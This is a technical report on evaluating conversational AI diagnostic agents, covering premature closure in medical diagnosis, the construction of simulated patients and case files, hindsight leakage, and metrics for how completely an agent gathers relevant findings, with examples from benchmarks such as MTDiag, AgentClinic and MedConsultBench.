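# Evaluating conversational diagnostic agents: completeness of questioning and reliability of conclusions

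## What a diagnostic interview must achieve and how it can fail

A conversational diagnostic agent is an AI system that interviews a patient and then states what may be wrong. Most current agents are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to act as a clinician. The patient types a complaint, and the agent asks questions and then names a condition or a short list of them. Many people already use general-purpose models this way. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases for testing such agents, reports that millions of people seek medical guidance from commercial models.

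Researchers test conversational diagnostic agents mostly on simulated patients, and they need a standard for a good interview to score the results. Medicine has such a standard and a long record of how physicians fall short of it.

### From complaint to conclusion

An interview starts from the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for seeking care, stated in their own words. The complaint rarely narrows the possible diagnoses much. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, count about 25 possible causes of chest discomfort and about 300 of headache.

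In the 1970s, researchers watched physicians and students question people trained to play patients, and asked the questioners to think aloud. Both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early and then gathered information to confirm or refute them, rather than working through 300 causes in order. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a 2020 review, reports that experts differed from novices in the quality of their hypotheses rather than in their method. It also reports that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on another. If that carries over to AI agents, a test with a handful of cases is nearly useless for predicting how an agent will do on others.

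Clinicians call the list of candidate conditions the differential diagnosis, and their next questions should help tell those conditions apart. Croskerry and colleagues describe clinicians choosing questions that could rule in one condition and rule out others with the same complaint. A clinician deciding between a tension-type headache and an inflamed artery learns little from asking how long the pain has lasted, but much more from asking whether the jaw aches during chewing, because the expected answer differs between the two conditions. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) concludes that a hypothesis that survives several such challenges is robust.

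A "no" can be as useful as a "yes". Clinicians call an absent finding a relevant negative if it makes some condition less likely. (A finding is a single piece of clinical evidence, such as a symptom, a past illness or a test result.) The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) gives an extreme case: every patient with polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease, has pain or stiffness, so a patient with neither does not have it. Few negatives are that decisive. A transcript contains a relevant negative only if somebody asked about the finding, so a reader can't count jaw pain as absent just because the patient never mentioned it.

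The clinician must then decide when to stop gathering information. The National Academies describe checking throughout the process whether the information collected so far is enough. The aim is to reduce uncertainty until a good decision about care is possible, not to eliminate it, and how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the stakes. A modest suspicion of pulmonary embolism justifies testing or treatment because delay can do serious harm. Clinicians need more certainty when unnecessary treatment would be harmful. Before settling on a diagnosis, the clinician checks whether it explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is sufficient. The clinician should then tell the patient the conclusion and how uncertain it is.

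### How physicians stop too soon

The best-known failure is premature closure, a term the literature uses in two ways. Croskerry and colleagues use it for a diagnostic decision made without gathering enough information to rule out other causes. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) defines it as a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The two often coincide, but a physician can collect every finding that points to a second disease and still never think of it. An evaluation that only counts questions would catch the first kind of failure and miss the second, so this report uses the term for both.

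UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* defines anchoring as letting first impressions unduly influence the diagnostic process. Chouayfati and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a line of questioning that serves only to confirm the initial hypothesis, which a grader can look for in a transcript. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with interns, sessions with anchoring took longer to reach the diagnosis and more often showed premature closure. The interns still reached the right diagnosis in 57 sessions (85%). The study was small, and the link is only a correlation.

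Satisfaction of search occurs when a clinician finds one condition, feels satisfied, and overlooks another, even though the first diagnosis may be correct. The term is prominent in radiology. A column in I.M. Matters (2011), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a radiologist who spotted a kidney tumor on an abdominal scan, stopped looking, and missed the early signs of appendicitis. The risk is common because more than half of people aged 65 and over have at least two conditions. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason to test agents on patients with several diseases.

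Graber and colleagues studied 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists, the physicians who treat adults for internal disease. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. The researchers reviewed the records for each case and interviewed the clinicians where they could. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and organizational ones, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, to 65, so 46 cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

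That last result bears directly on AI agents because most tests of language models measure medical knowledge. The study includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and its reviewers knew how each had ended, which makes an overlooked alternative look more obvious than it was at the bedside. It is better evidence of what goes wrong in known errors than of how often errors happen. A Swiss study from 2026, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, is stronger on frequency because its reviewers read hospital admissions in random order. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients (15%). Clinicians had failed to consider the correct diagnosis in 40 of those 52 patients and to order appropriate tests in 31.

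### A three-week headache

Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate the problem with two short dialogues based on a published case report. Both open with the same patient, who has had a persistent headache for about three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of large and medium-sized arteries that rarely appears before the age of 50. Prompt treatment can save patients' sight, but *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis* (Rodriguez-Pla, 2026) reports that 15 to 20% of untreated patients go permanently blind.

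In one dialogue, the agent asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain while chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms all three, and the agent diagnoses giant cell arteritis. In the other, the agent settles on migraine or tension headache straight away, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and concludes that the patient has a tension-type headache. The patient hid nothing, but the agent anchored on its first hypotheses and accepted a diagnosis too early, leaving the patient at risk of going blind in both eyes.

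*Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues, 2020) shows how informative those questions were. It pooled 68 studies of 14,037 patients whom doctors suspected of having the disease, and 30.5% did have it. Jaw pain on chewing occurred in 37.5% of patients with the disease and about 8% of those without, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.9. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the new odds. Starting from 30.5%, jaw pain raises the probability of disease to about 68%, and its absence lowers it to about 23%. Headache has a ratio of only 1.33 and raises the probability to 37%. The patient's own complaint was therefore nearly uninformative, and the interviewer had to ask about other symptoms to get useful evidence.

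Even the good dialogue leaves room for doubt. Multiplying the ratios for headache, scalp tenderness, jaw pain and disturbed vision gives a probability of roughly 86%, so about one in seven such patients would have something else. This calculation treats the four symptoms as independent, which they surely aren't quite. For a patient whom no doctor yet suspects of having the disease, the starting probability would be lower and so would the result. Van der Geest and colleagues conclude that no single symptom or blood test is conclusive and that patients need imaging or a biopsy. The treatment is steroids, which start at a high dose, taper off over a year or more and can have serious toxic effects. The good interview therefore supports a strong suspicion and a prompt referral for imaging or a biopsy, which is somewhat less than the definite diagnosis the agent gave.

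### Two questions and four outcomes

An evaluation of a diagnostic agent must therefore test whether the agent gathered enough information and whether its conclusion follows from that information.

The answers can differ. An agent that asks two questions and then declines to name a disease, because two answers don't justify one, has gathered too little but reasoned properly about what it had. An agent that hears about the jaw, the scalp and the failing vision and still concludes "tension headache" has done its asking well and thrown the evidence away. Call a conclusion supported if the evidence in the transcript justifies it, whether or not it later proves right. Crossing that with correctness gives four outcomes, here for a patient with a three-week headache:

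| | Supported by the transcript | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | *Sound diagnosis.* The agent elicits jaw pain, scalp tenderness and visual changes, and reports a strong suspicion of giant cell arteritis. The biopsy confirms it. | *Lucky guess.* The agent hears "headache for three weeks", asks nothing useful and names giant cell arteritis. The patient happens to have it. |
| **Incorrect** | *Reasonable error.* The agent elicits the same findings and reports the same suspicion. The patient turns out to have another disease. | *Unreasonable error.* The agent asks about stress and screen time and names tension-type headache. The patient has giant cell arteritis. |

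Accuracy, the usual score, distinguishes the rows but not the columns, so a lucky guess gets full marks. Chouayfati and colleagues call a correct diagnosis made without enough evidence a "diagnostic hallucination". The same guess may be wrong for the next patient. Perhaps 15 to 30 in 100,000 people over 50 develop giant cell arteritis each year in North America, so an agent that names it for every long headache would nearly always be wrong in a clinic. It might still do rather well on a test with many rare diseases. One of the sources for *MTDiag* is a set of 415 cases from a journal of case reports, and journals publish cases because they are rare or strange. An agent that habitually guesses exotic diseases would score better on such cases than its performance in a clinic would justify.

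Scoring an agent on accuracy also penalizes reasonable errors, which skill cannot eliminate. The National Academies classify some diagnostic errors as no-fault, such as those that occur when a disease presents atypically or the patient gives misleading information. Seven of the 100 cases that Graber and colleagues studied involved only no-fault errors. Tuning an agent to eliminate such errors will teach it to discount good evidence.

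The columns are harder to score than the rows. Evaluators can check a diagnosis against an answer key, but to judge whether the interview gathered enough evidence, they have to decide how much is enough for each disease and then look for it in the transcript.

### Why exam questions cannot settle it

For years the standard test of a medical language model was the multiple-choice question, often from a licensing exam. The examiner has already interviewed the patient and written down what matters, so the model has no chance to gather too little. Kesmen and colleagues argue that these tests mainly measure retrieval of stored knowledge, which, going by the physicians' record, is seldom the weak point. The format also makes it hard to judge whether a model's answer is well supported, because a correct guess gets the same score as a well-founded choice. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying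 and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, point out that multiple-choice tests generally assume one option is right and reward picking it, which leaves little room to see whether a model recognizes that no answer is justified. Exam-style results also overstate how well models perform when they have to obtain the evidence by asking. All six models that Kesmen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored lower under that condition.

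### The parts of a simulated test

The alternative is to make the agent conduct the interview. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall et al., 2024) does this with four parts that later work has reused. The agent under test plays the doctor and can ask a limited number of questions. A simulated patient, also a language model, answers from a file of symptoms and medical history. It is not given the diagnosis, so it cannot reveal it. A separate program supplies test results when the agent requests a particular test. This part matters because some of the best evidence cannot be obtained through conversation. For example, a thickened artery at the temple has a likelihood ratio of 4.7 for giant cell arteritis, about the same as jaw pain, but finding it requires a physical examination. A grader, which is given the true diagnosis, decides whether the agent found it.

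*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still uses this design, with a default limit of 20 turns. The agent ends the interview by stating its final diagnosis with a set phrase. A judge model then outputs yes or no depending on whether the diagnosis and the answer key describe the same disease.

A yes-or-no verdict of that kind only determines which of the table's two rows an interview belongs in. To determine the column, the grader also needs the transcript, a list of the findings in the case, and a simulated patient that reveals those findings only when asked. If the patient mentions the aching jaw in the opening sentence, the transcript will contain the decisive finding whether or not the agent would have asked about it.

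## Building cases and simulated patients that do not give the answer away

To keep a symptom such as an aching jaw out of the transcript until an agent asks about it, builders need a sound case file as well as a simulated patient that doesn't volunteer the symptom. They generally start by choosing cases with a trustworthy diagnosis, then list the findings, decide which ones the patient could know, set rules for revealing them, test the patient, and freeze it so that every agent meets the same one. Early mistakes are the hardest to fix, because a patient that follows its rules will still repeat any errors in the case file.

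### Where the cases come from

*MTDiag* draws on three kinds of cases:

| | DDXPlus | MIMIC-IV | Case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Computer-generated, with 49 diseases | Real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, 2008–2019 | Real patients with rare or puzzling diseases, from the *American Journal of Case Reports* |
| Cases used | 1.3 million | 68,346 | 415 |
| Source of the diagnosis | The program that generated the patient | An emergency physician, or the hospital at discharge | The treating doctors, in a peer-reviewed report |
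| Risk that models saw the cases in training | Moderate: public data, but no published story to remember | Low: users must agree not to share the records | High: free to read online |

Each DDXPlus patient's diagnosis is certain by construction, but the patients aren't very realistic. The program that generated them picked each opening complaint at random, so a patient may start with something no one would see a doctor about.

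Many patients in the hospital records could never have typed their symptoms into a chat window. Starting from 425,087 emergency visits, Chouayfati and colleagues removed patients who had arrived by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10, needed immediate resuscitation or had no diagnosis on file. They then kept one visit per patient. About 49,000 of the remaining patients went home with only a preliminary diagnosis from the emergency physician. The other 19,000 or so were admitted and had a full work-up. The team kept admitted patients only if a discharge diagnosis matched one that the emergency physicians had already made, and concedes that this may favor the model. The rule excludes patients whose disease misled the first doctor, the patients most likely to expose premature closure.

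*AgentClinic* narrowed the same database differently. Each case needed a single right answer, so it used 200 of the roughly 6,000 patients with one diagnosis and excluded the roughly 34,000 with several.

Published case reports tend to have the firmest diagnoses. For *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where tissue samples often confirmed the disease. But a model may have seen a report and its diagnosis during training. This contamination is especially damaging in an interactive test, because an agent that recognizes the patient from the opening line can give the diagnosis without asking any questions. Chouayfati and colleagues note that their simulated dialogue looks very different from the original prose, but they leave it to later work to test whether that helps. One possible check is to compare a model's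 accuracy on reports published before and after its training cutoff. The *Hx2Dx* reports run from 1992 to June 2026, so they would allow this comparison for many models.

Some of the *AgentClinic* cases carry the same risk because they began as licensing-exam questions that may have been in the training data of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. *AgentClinic* cites the weak relation between models' exam scores and their interview scores as some reassurance, but prior exposure could still help on individual cases.

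### Hindsight in the record

Hospital records give away the diagnosis more subtly, because much of the account was written by a doctor who already knew it, and that knowledge shaped what they included.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much case descriptions written with hindsight help a model. They gave four small models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and had them pick the diagnosis from 50 groups. The models averaged 25.4% accuracy with roughly the information the hospital had at triage, such as the complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses. They averaged 39.7% with the kind of summary that benchmarks use, which a language model writes from the finished record, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary.

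Builders usually try to keep a case from giving away the answer by filtering out the name of the disease. Zhu and colleagues deleted the diagnostic terms from every version, and the gaps stayed about as wide. Other words were just as informative. For example, *melena*, the black stool that follows bleeding in the gut, points to a gastrointestinal hemorrhage without naming it. Some of this extra information might have come out in a good interview anyway, but MIMIC-IV has no bedside notes from arrival that would show how much, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Although builders are more careful to hide the final diagnosis from the program that simulates laboratory results, revealing it had a negligible effect, changing the diagnostic signal in those results by at most 1.4 percentage points.

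The opening complaint should come from the triage record, and the discharge summary should be used only for the patient's hidden findings. Those findings will still lean toward the diagnosis, because a doctor who suspects a bleed writes down the color of the stool and may leave out much else. *MTDiag* includes some hospital histories that earlier researchers had screened for the name of the disease. Chouayfati and colleagues consider these histories free of leakage, but the results of Zhu and colleagues make that hard to accept. The agent does start with only the chief complaint, so information shaped by hindsight can reach it only through the patient's answers.

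### From a story to a list of findings

To score an interview, an evaluator needs the case as a list rather than a narrative. *MTDiag* turns each case into a record with four parts. The first identifies the source. The second holds the diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses and a note of how reliable they are, and is hidden from both the agent and the model that writes the patient's sentences. The third holds background facts such as age, medication, family history and test results. The fourth holds the chief complaint and the full list of symptoms, each with whatever the source provides on its onset, duration, location and severity, and on what makes it better or worse.

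Every diagnosis gets a code from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Symptoms get codes from the UMLS, a thesaurus that links more than 200 medical vocabularies. "Jaw claudication" and "my jaw aches when I chew" should get the same code, so that a program can detect that the agent asked about a finding however the agent worded the question. The *MTDiag* metrics depend on this matching.

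Chouayfati and colleagues first tried to assign the codes with a language model, MedGemma, but it invented some. They settled on two conventional programs. One picks out medical phrases, and the other finds the closest UMLS entry for each phrase and records how similar the two are. Terms with similar spellings can differ in meaning, so a person should still check at least the findings that decide the diagnosis.

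*MTDiag* also distinguishes symptoms the patient denies from symptoms whose presence is unknown. DDXPlus doesn't need this distinction because any symptom missing from a generated patient's list counts as absent. In a hospital record, a missing symptom usually means that nobody wrote it down. A simulated patient based on such a record therefore supplies false relevant negatives if it answers "no" to everything the record leaves out. For instance, a "no" about jaw pain would count against giant cell arteritis even if the record didn't mention whether the patient had jaw pain.

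Builders differ in how they handle questions that the case doesn't cover. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a patient without the requested information gives an uncertain, unavailable or negative answer. The first two are safe, but a negative answer may be false. Test results need a rule too. The program that supplies them in *AgentClinic* may report normal readings for any test that isn't in its data, so an agent that sensibly orders an unrecorded scan could receive false evidence against the true disease. Ravenda and colleagues, who keep test results separate from the patient's script, report such a test as unavailable. This is more accurate, but it leaves a small clue, because an available result means that the real doctors thought the test worth ordering.

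### Fixed sentences or free role-play

The simplest simulated patient is a language model that is given a case file and told to play the patient. In *AgentClinic*, the patient answers in one to three sentences. Three physicians who rated the dialogues gave the patient an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism, and complained that it was wordy and kept repeating the doctor's questions. Because the model improvises, it can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it can also make things up.

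*MTDiag* uses two models to simulate the patient. UserLM-8B, which Microsoft trained on people's messages to ChatGPT, writes several sentences for each finding ahead of time. Some are precise, some colloquial, and some second-hand, as when the patient reports what his wife has noticed. During the interview, MedGemma reads the agent's question and picks one or more of the stored sentences, without writing anything itself. People can therefore check everything the patient might say before any interview begins, and MedGemma can't invent a new symptom partway through.

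The selecting model can still pick a sentence that doesn't fit the question, and because it may combine sentences, it can reveal too much at once. The current release also has a limited set of phrasings for each symptom, while real patients describe the same symptom in many more ways. Chouayfati and colleagues do not report results across several models, so they have not yet shown that this design produces fairer scores than role-play does.

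### Rules for revealing findings

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common problems with simulated patients. Ravenda and colleagues explain that oversharing ruins a test because agents can score well while asking little if the patient recites the script in reply to an open question.

Suppose a case has ten relevant findings. One agent obtains eight of them by asking eight pointed questions. Another says "Tell me everything about how you've been feeling", and a talkative patient lists the same eight. Both agents reach 80% coverage, the share of relevant findings obtained, and any bonus for brevity would put the second agent ahead even though its questioning was less thorough. With a patient who answers only what is asked, the second agent might have obtained one or two findings.

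*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer rule. Its procedure, PsyCPG, turns psychiatric case records into profiles for a role-playing model and gives each fact one of four disclosure levels. The patient may volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic comes up, give it only in answer to a direct question, or hold it back at first because it is sensitive. The 212 profiles contain 2,480 facts. The patient may volunteer only 404 of them, and another 365 are things only a clinician would know, such as a physical examination result.

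A file for the patient with the three-week headache might look like this (the neck stiffness and weight loss are additions for illustration):

| Finding | In the record | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache for three weeks | Present | Patient | In the opening sentence |
| Scalp tenderness | Present | Patient | When the agent asks about the scalp or about touch |
| Jaw pain on chewing | Present | Patient | Only on a direct question |
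| Neck stiffness | Denied | Patient: "No" | Only on a direct question |
| Weight loss | Not known | Patient: "I'm not sure" | Only on a direct question |
| Thickened artery at the temple | Present | Examination program | When the agent requests the examination |

Simulated patients can also invent symptoms, which misleads even agents that reason well. For example, a patient with a tension headache might say yes to jaw pain because the agent's question suggested it. The agent then reasonably diagnoses giant cell arteritis, and the grader marks it wrong. This probably lowers the scores of thorough agents most, since every extra question gives the patient another chance to make something up.

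A simulated patient can also be too vague. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tested GPT-4o-Mini as the agent with a simple patient, then made the patient more realistic in stages. Diagnostic accuracy and coverage fell as the patient disclosed less and spoke less clearly. Both should fall for any agent, but a result for one old model can't show whether they would fall by the same amount for all agents.

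*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) took an existing simulator, PatientSim, whose answers often contained enough detail for a diagnosis, and made its patients less specific about their current symptoms. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic. However, a plain, direct question must still bring out the decisive findings. Otherwise, agents can solve the case only by guessing, and their scores will reflect luck.

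Builders can make a simulated patient difficult by changing what the patient emphasizes, without changing the facts of the case. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* uses a patient who has settled on a wrong self-diagnosis and stresses whatever fits it. The contrary findings remain available, so an agent that accepts the self-diagnosis is at fault.

### Testing the patient before testing the agent

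Mohammadi and colleagues tested their simulated patients by having two psychology experts interview them. They prepared 30 psychiatric cases in two versions, both played by GPT-5.6 Terra. In one, the model received the raw case and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it received a PsyCPG profile with a life story, personality traits and the list of facts with their disclosure levels. Each expert interviewed all 30 cases once, 15 in each version, without knowing which version they had. After at most 16 exchanges, they wrote down their diagnoses, then saw the source case and scored the patient.

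| | Raw case | PsyCPG profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality (out of 5) | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Interviews with any error | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Excessive disclosure | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Artificial expression | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Unsupported clinical facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the case | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Given only the raw case, the simulated patient overshared in more than a third of the interviews. Invented facts were rare in both versions, so most of the improvement came from how the patient talked and how much it revealed.

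The last row is harder to interpret. Experts recovered the diagnosis more often, which suggests that the patients are more coherent. But the model that wrote the profiles was given the diagnosis and its official criteria, and Mohammadi and colleagues concede that the details it added may contain clues, so some of the extra matches could come from leakage. The difference also comes from only five cases and could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

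The experiment has other limits. Only one expert rated each interview, so we don't know whether the two experts would have agreed. The team developed the scoring form for this study, and nobody has validated it. All the interviews were in Persian and used a single model. The experiment compared whole packages, so the disclosure levels may account for only part of the improvement. It also didn't compare the simulated patients with real ones.

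Quality control can distort a test by changing its mix of diseases. PsyCPG's automatic checks accepted 212 of 320 cases, including 38 of 40 cases of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders but only 36 of 76 cases of mood disorders. An evaluator who filters cases this way should report the mix before and after.

### The same patient for every agent

Once the simulated patient passes its checks, the builder freezes the case file, the instructions and the model that plays the patient. Ravenda and colleagues also run the patient at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most likely wording each time. Conversations will still differ because agents ask different questions, but an agent no longer gains from getting a patient that happens to volunteer more information.

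In *AgentClinic*, the diagnostic agent's accuracy varied with the model playing the patient. GPT-4 was always the agent, and its accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral-8x7B. *AgentClinic* also reports that GPT-3.5 patients tended to echo the question, while GPT-4 patients were more likely to add information. For example, when asked about recent infections, one GPT-4 patient mentioned several colds and a stomach bug.

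These differences are small relative to the uncertainty, since the 95% interval around GPT-4's own score ran from 44% to 58%. Language models can also recognize their own text and tend to favor it, so GPT-4 may have done better because the same model played the patient. A GPT-3.5 agent scored only slightly higher with the more forthcoming GPT-4 patient (38%) than with the GPT-3.5 patient (37%). These models are now years old, but Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, PULSE-CARE, in which changing the patient simulator changed agents' scores substantially.

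*AgentClinic* also gave patients biases, such as a conviction that they had cancer or distrust of the doctor because of gender or race. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48% with patients who had biased beliefs about their illness, and barely changed with those who distrusted the doctor. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33% across the patient biases. Part of GPT-4's apparent robustness may come from patients who never showed the assigned bias, because GPT-4 openly refused to act on the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues about gender bias. An evaluator who adds a behavior to a patient has to read the transcripts to confirm that it occurred.

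### An acceptance test

The evaluator should set the pass marks for these checks before running any agent.

1. Say "Tell me everything." The patient should reveal only the facts that the file allows it to volunteer.
2. Ask directly about every finding in the file that the patient could know, once in medical terms and once in everyday words. The patient should confirm what is present, deny what the file marks as denied, and be unsure about the rest.
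3. Ask leading questions about symptoms that aren't in the file, such as "Your jaw must hurt too?" Any "yes" is a failure.
4. Ask for the diagnosis and for test results. The patient should have neither.
5. Repeat some questions late in a long conversation and again in a new one. The wording may change, but the facts may not.
6. Have clinicians who don't know the case interview the patient, and have a model guess the diagnosis from the opening complaint alone. The clinicians should usually succeed and the model should usually fail.
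7. Run several agents against a second patient model from a different developer. If their order changes, report both orders.

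## Measuring how much relevant evidence the agent gathered

If a simulated patient reveals a finding only when asked, an evaluator can measure what share of the relevant findings each agent uncovers. Someone must first list the relevant findings, and the same interview can score quite differently under two reasonable lists.

### Where the list comes from

The most flexible option is a checklist that a clinician writes for the case. It can include items that matter for treatment but not for the diagnosis, such as allergies. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), a study of switching between language models during a conversation, the grading instructions give 1 point for an item the agent covered fully, 0.5 for partial or unclear coverage and 0 for a miss. Checklists favor the habits of whoever wrote them, and half points give graders more room to disagree.

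Lists based on diagnostic guidelines depend less on one clinician's preferences. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had clinicians use medical society publications to list the features relevant to each of 26 diseases. The breast cancer list has 16 features, including a lump and radiation treatment of the chest in youth, and the clinicians marked nine as highly important. Few patients have more than a handful of these features, so an agent gets much of its credit for establishing which ones are absent. Guideline lists favor textbook presentations and careful screening for risk factors.

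A database of diseases and symptoms requires even less work from clinicians, because it already covers thousands of diseases. Chouayfati and colleagues propose using the Human Phenotype Ontology, which records how often each symptom occurs in a disease. They suggest a weight of 1.0 for a symptom that every patient has, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for progressively less frequent ones, and 0.1 for very rare ones. These weights favor common symptoms, which aren't always the most informative. For giant cell arteritis, headache would outweigh jaw pain, which is much more informative.

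The last option is to use the case's own record. In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) extract the findings from the history section of a hospital note and measure what share of them the agent elicits. They call the note a silver standard, meaning a usable but imperfect reference. This method favors agents that ask what the original doctor asked and gives no credit for better questions the doctor didn't think of. Any hindsight in the note also affects the score.

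Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined these sources in *MedConsultBench*. They defined at most 12 key facts for each diagnosis by mining past cases and guidelines, then had clinicians prune the result. Much of the material came from 35,792 online consultations in China, so the lists partly reflect what doctors on such services usually ask.

Lists tied to the correct diagnosis can give no credit for reasonable questions about other diseases. Suppose a patient with undiagnosed giant cell arteritis has had a headache for three weeks. The agent should ask about flashing lights or nausea to check for migraine, but those questions count as irrelevant on a list for giant cell arteritis. An evaluator can fix this by adding the findings that distinguish the correct diagnosis from the main alternatives.

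Coverage should always use the list of relevant evidence for the true disease. Chouayfati and colleagues refer to the diagnosed disease in one place and to the true one in another. If the list came from the agent's own diagnosis, an agent that asked only about stress and screen time and then concluded "tension-type headache" could score very well even if that diagnosis was wrong.

### Asking about a finding and obtaining it

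Benchmarks differ in whether they count what the agent asks about or the information it obtains. Chouayfati et al. count the symptoms that appear in the agent's questions, while Zhou et al. and Qiao et al. count the facts revealed in the conversation.

An agent can ask about a finding without learning whether the patient has it. A patient whose jaw aches at every meal may answer "Do you have jaw claudication?" with "I'm not sure what that is", which leaves the transcript with no evidence either way. The simulator can also cause this problem. In *MedConsultBench*, a program matches each question to one of 100 question types learned from real doctors and releases the facts that go with that type. A question that fits none of the types gets a stock deflection, even if it is sensible.

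Evaluators should record both how many findings the agent asks about and how many it obtains, because the gap between the two counts helps locate the fault. If an agent asks about many findings but obtains few, evaluators should look for jargon, vague answers that the agent accepted, or a patient who withholds too much. If it obtains many findings it never asked about, the patient is probably oversharing.

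### Precision, recall and weighted recall

Let *R* be the set of relevant findings and *Q* the set of findings the agent asked about.

- **Recall** is the number of findings in both sets divided by the number in *R*. It measures how much of the relevant evidence the agent sought.
- **Precision** is the number in both sets divided by the number in *Q*. It measures how much of the questioning was relevant.
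- **Weighted recall** gives each relevant finding a weight, such as its frequency in the disease, and divides the total weight the agent covered by the total weight in *R*.

To measure what the agent obtained, replace *Q* with the set of findings that the transcript establishes as present or absent.

In an invented case, a disease has six relevant findings with weights of 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 3. Each question covers one finding, the patient answers every question clearly, and nobody repeats a question.

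| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant findings covered | First four | First two | All six |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Weighted recall | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Agent B has perfect precision because it stopped before asking anything irrelevant. Agent C found all the relevant evidence, but half of its questions produced none. Agent A missed only the two least common findings, so weighting raises its recall from 0.67 to 0.83. Which agent is best depends on which findings each one missed and how much of a burden each question is. Twelve questions are a small burden in a chat about a persistent headache but may be far too many for someone having a stroke.

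Combining these numbers into one score hides that judgment in a formula. Chouayfati and colleagues take the average weight per question and multiply it by a penalty for interviews much shorter or longer than the list of findings. In the invented case, A scores 0.42, B scores 0.25 and C scores 0.13, even though C is the only agent that gathered all the evidence.

The completeness score in *MedConsultBench* rewards speed even more. It is the share of key facts the agent obtained, multiplied by the maximum number of turns (20) and divided by the number of turns the agent used. B scores highest, at 3.33, although it missed two-thirds of the findings. A scores 2.67 and C scores 1.67.

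This makes the published results hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (0.81) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.80) scored highest. The speed factor is never below 1, so these two models obtained at most about 80% of the key facts on average, and perhaps much less. Real consultations scored 1.785, which could mean full coverage after about 11 turns or half coverage after five or six. The doctors also had an advantage, since consultations like theirs helped define the key facts.

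### AIPatient Arena: polite questions, missing history

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on coverage. They built simulated patients from the records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Twelve models each played a doctor in an outpatient clinic, asking one question per turn for at most 15 turns before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

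GPT-5 graded every consultation on eight dimensions. Each dimension started at 5 points, and GPT-5 subtracted a fixed amount for each failure it found, up to a limit for each type of failure. For coverage, it subtracted one point if the agent left out a critical area altogether and half a point if the agent left out a less important one.

| Dimension | Examples of failures | Range of model averages (out of 5) |
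|---|---|---|
| Questioning skill | Repetitive, unclear or leading questions | 4.43–4.99 |
| Professional conduct | Disrespect, unfounded assumptions, lack of empathy | 4.38–4.93 |
| Clarity of explanations | Unexplained medical terms | 3.80–4.72 |
| Integration of information | Omissions or inventions in the summary | 3.19–4.21 |
| Medication safety | Harmful or unsuitable drugs | 3.13–3.78 |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | Wrong diagnosis, flawed argument | 2.63–3.55 |
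| Handling of unclear answers | No follow-up to "I'm not sure" | 2.57–3.32 |
| Information coverage | Whole areas of the history left out | 2.08–3.02 |

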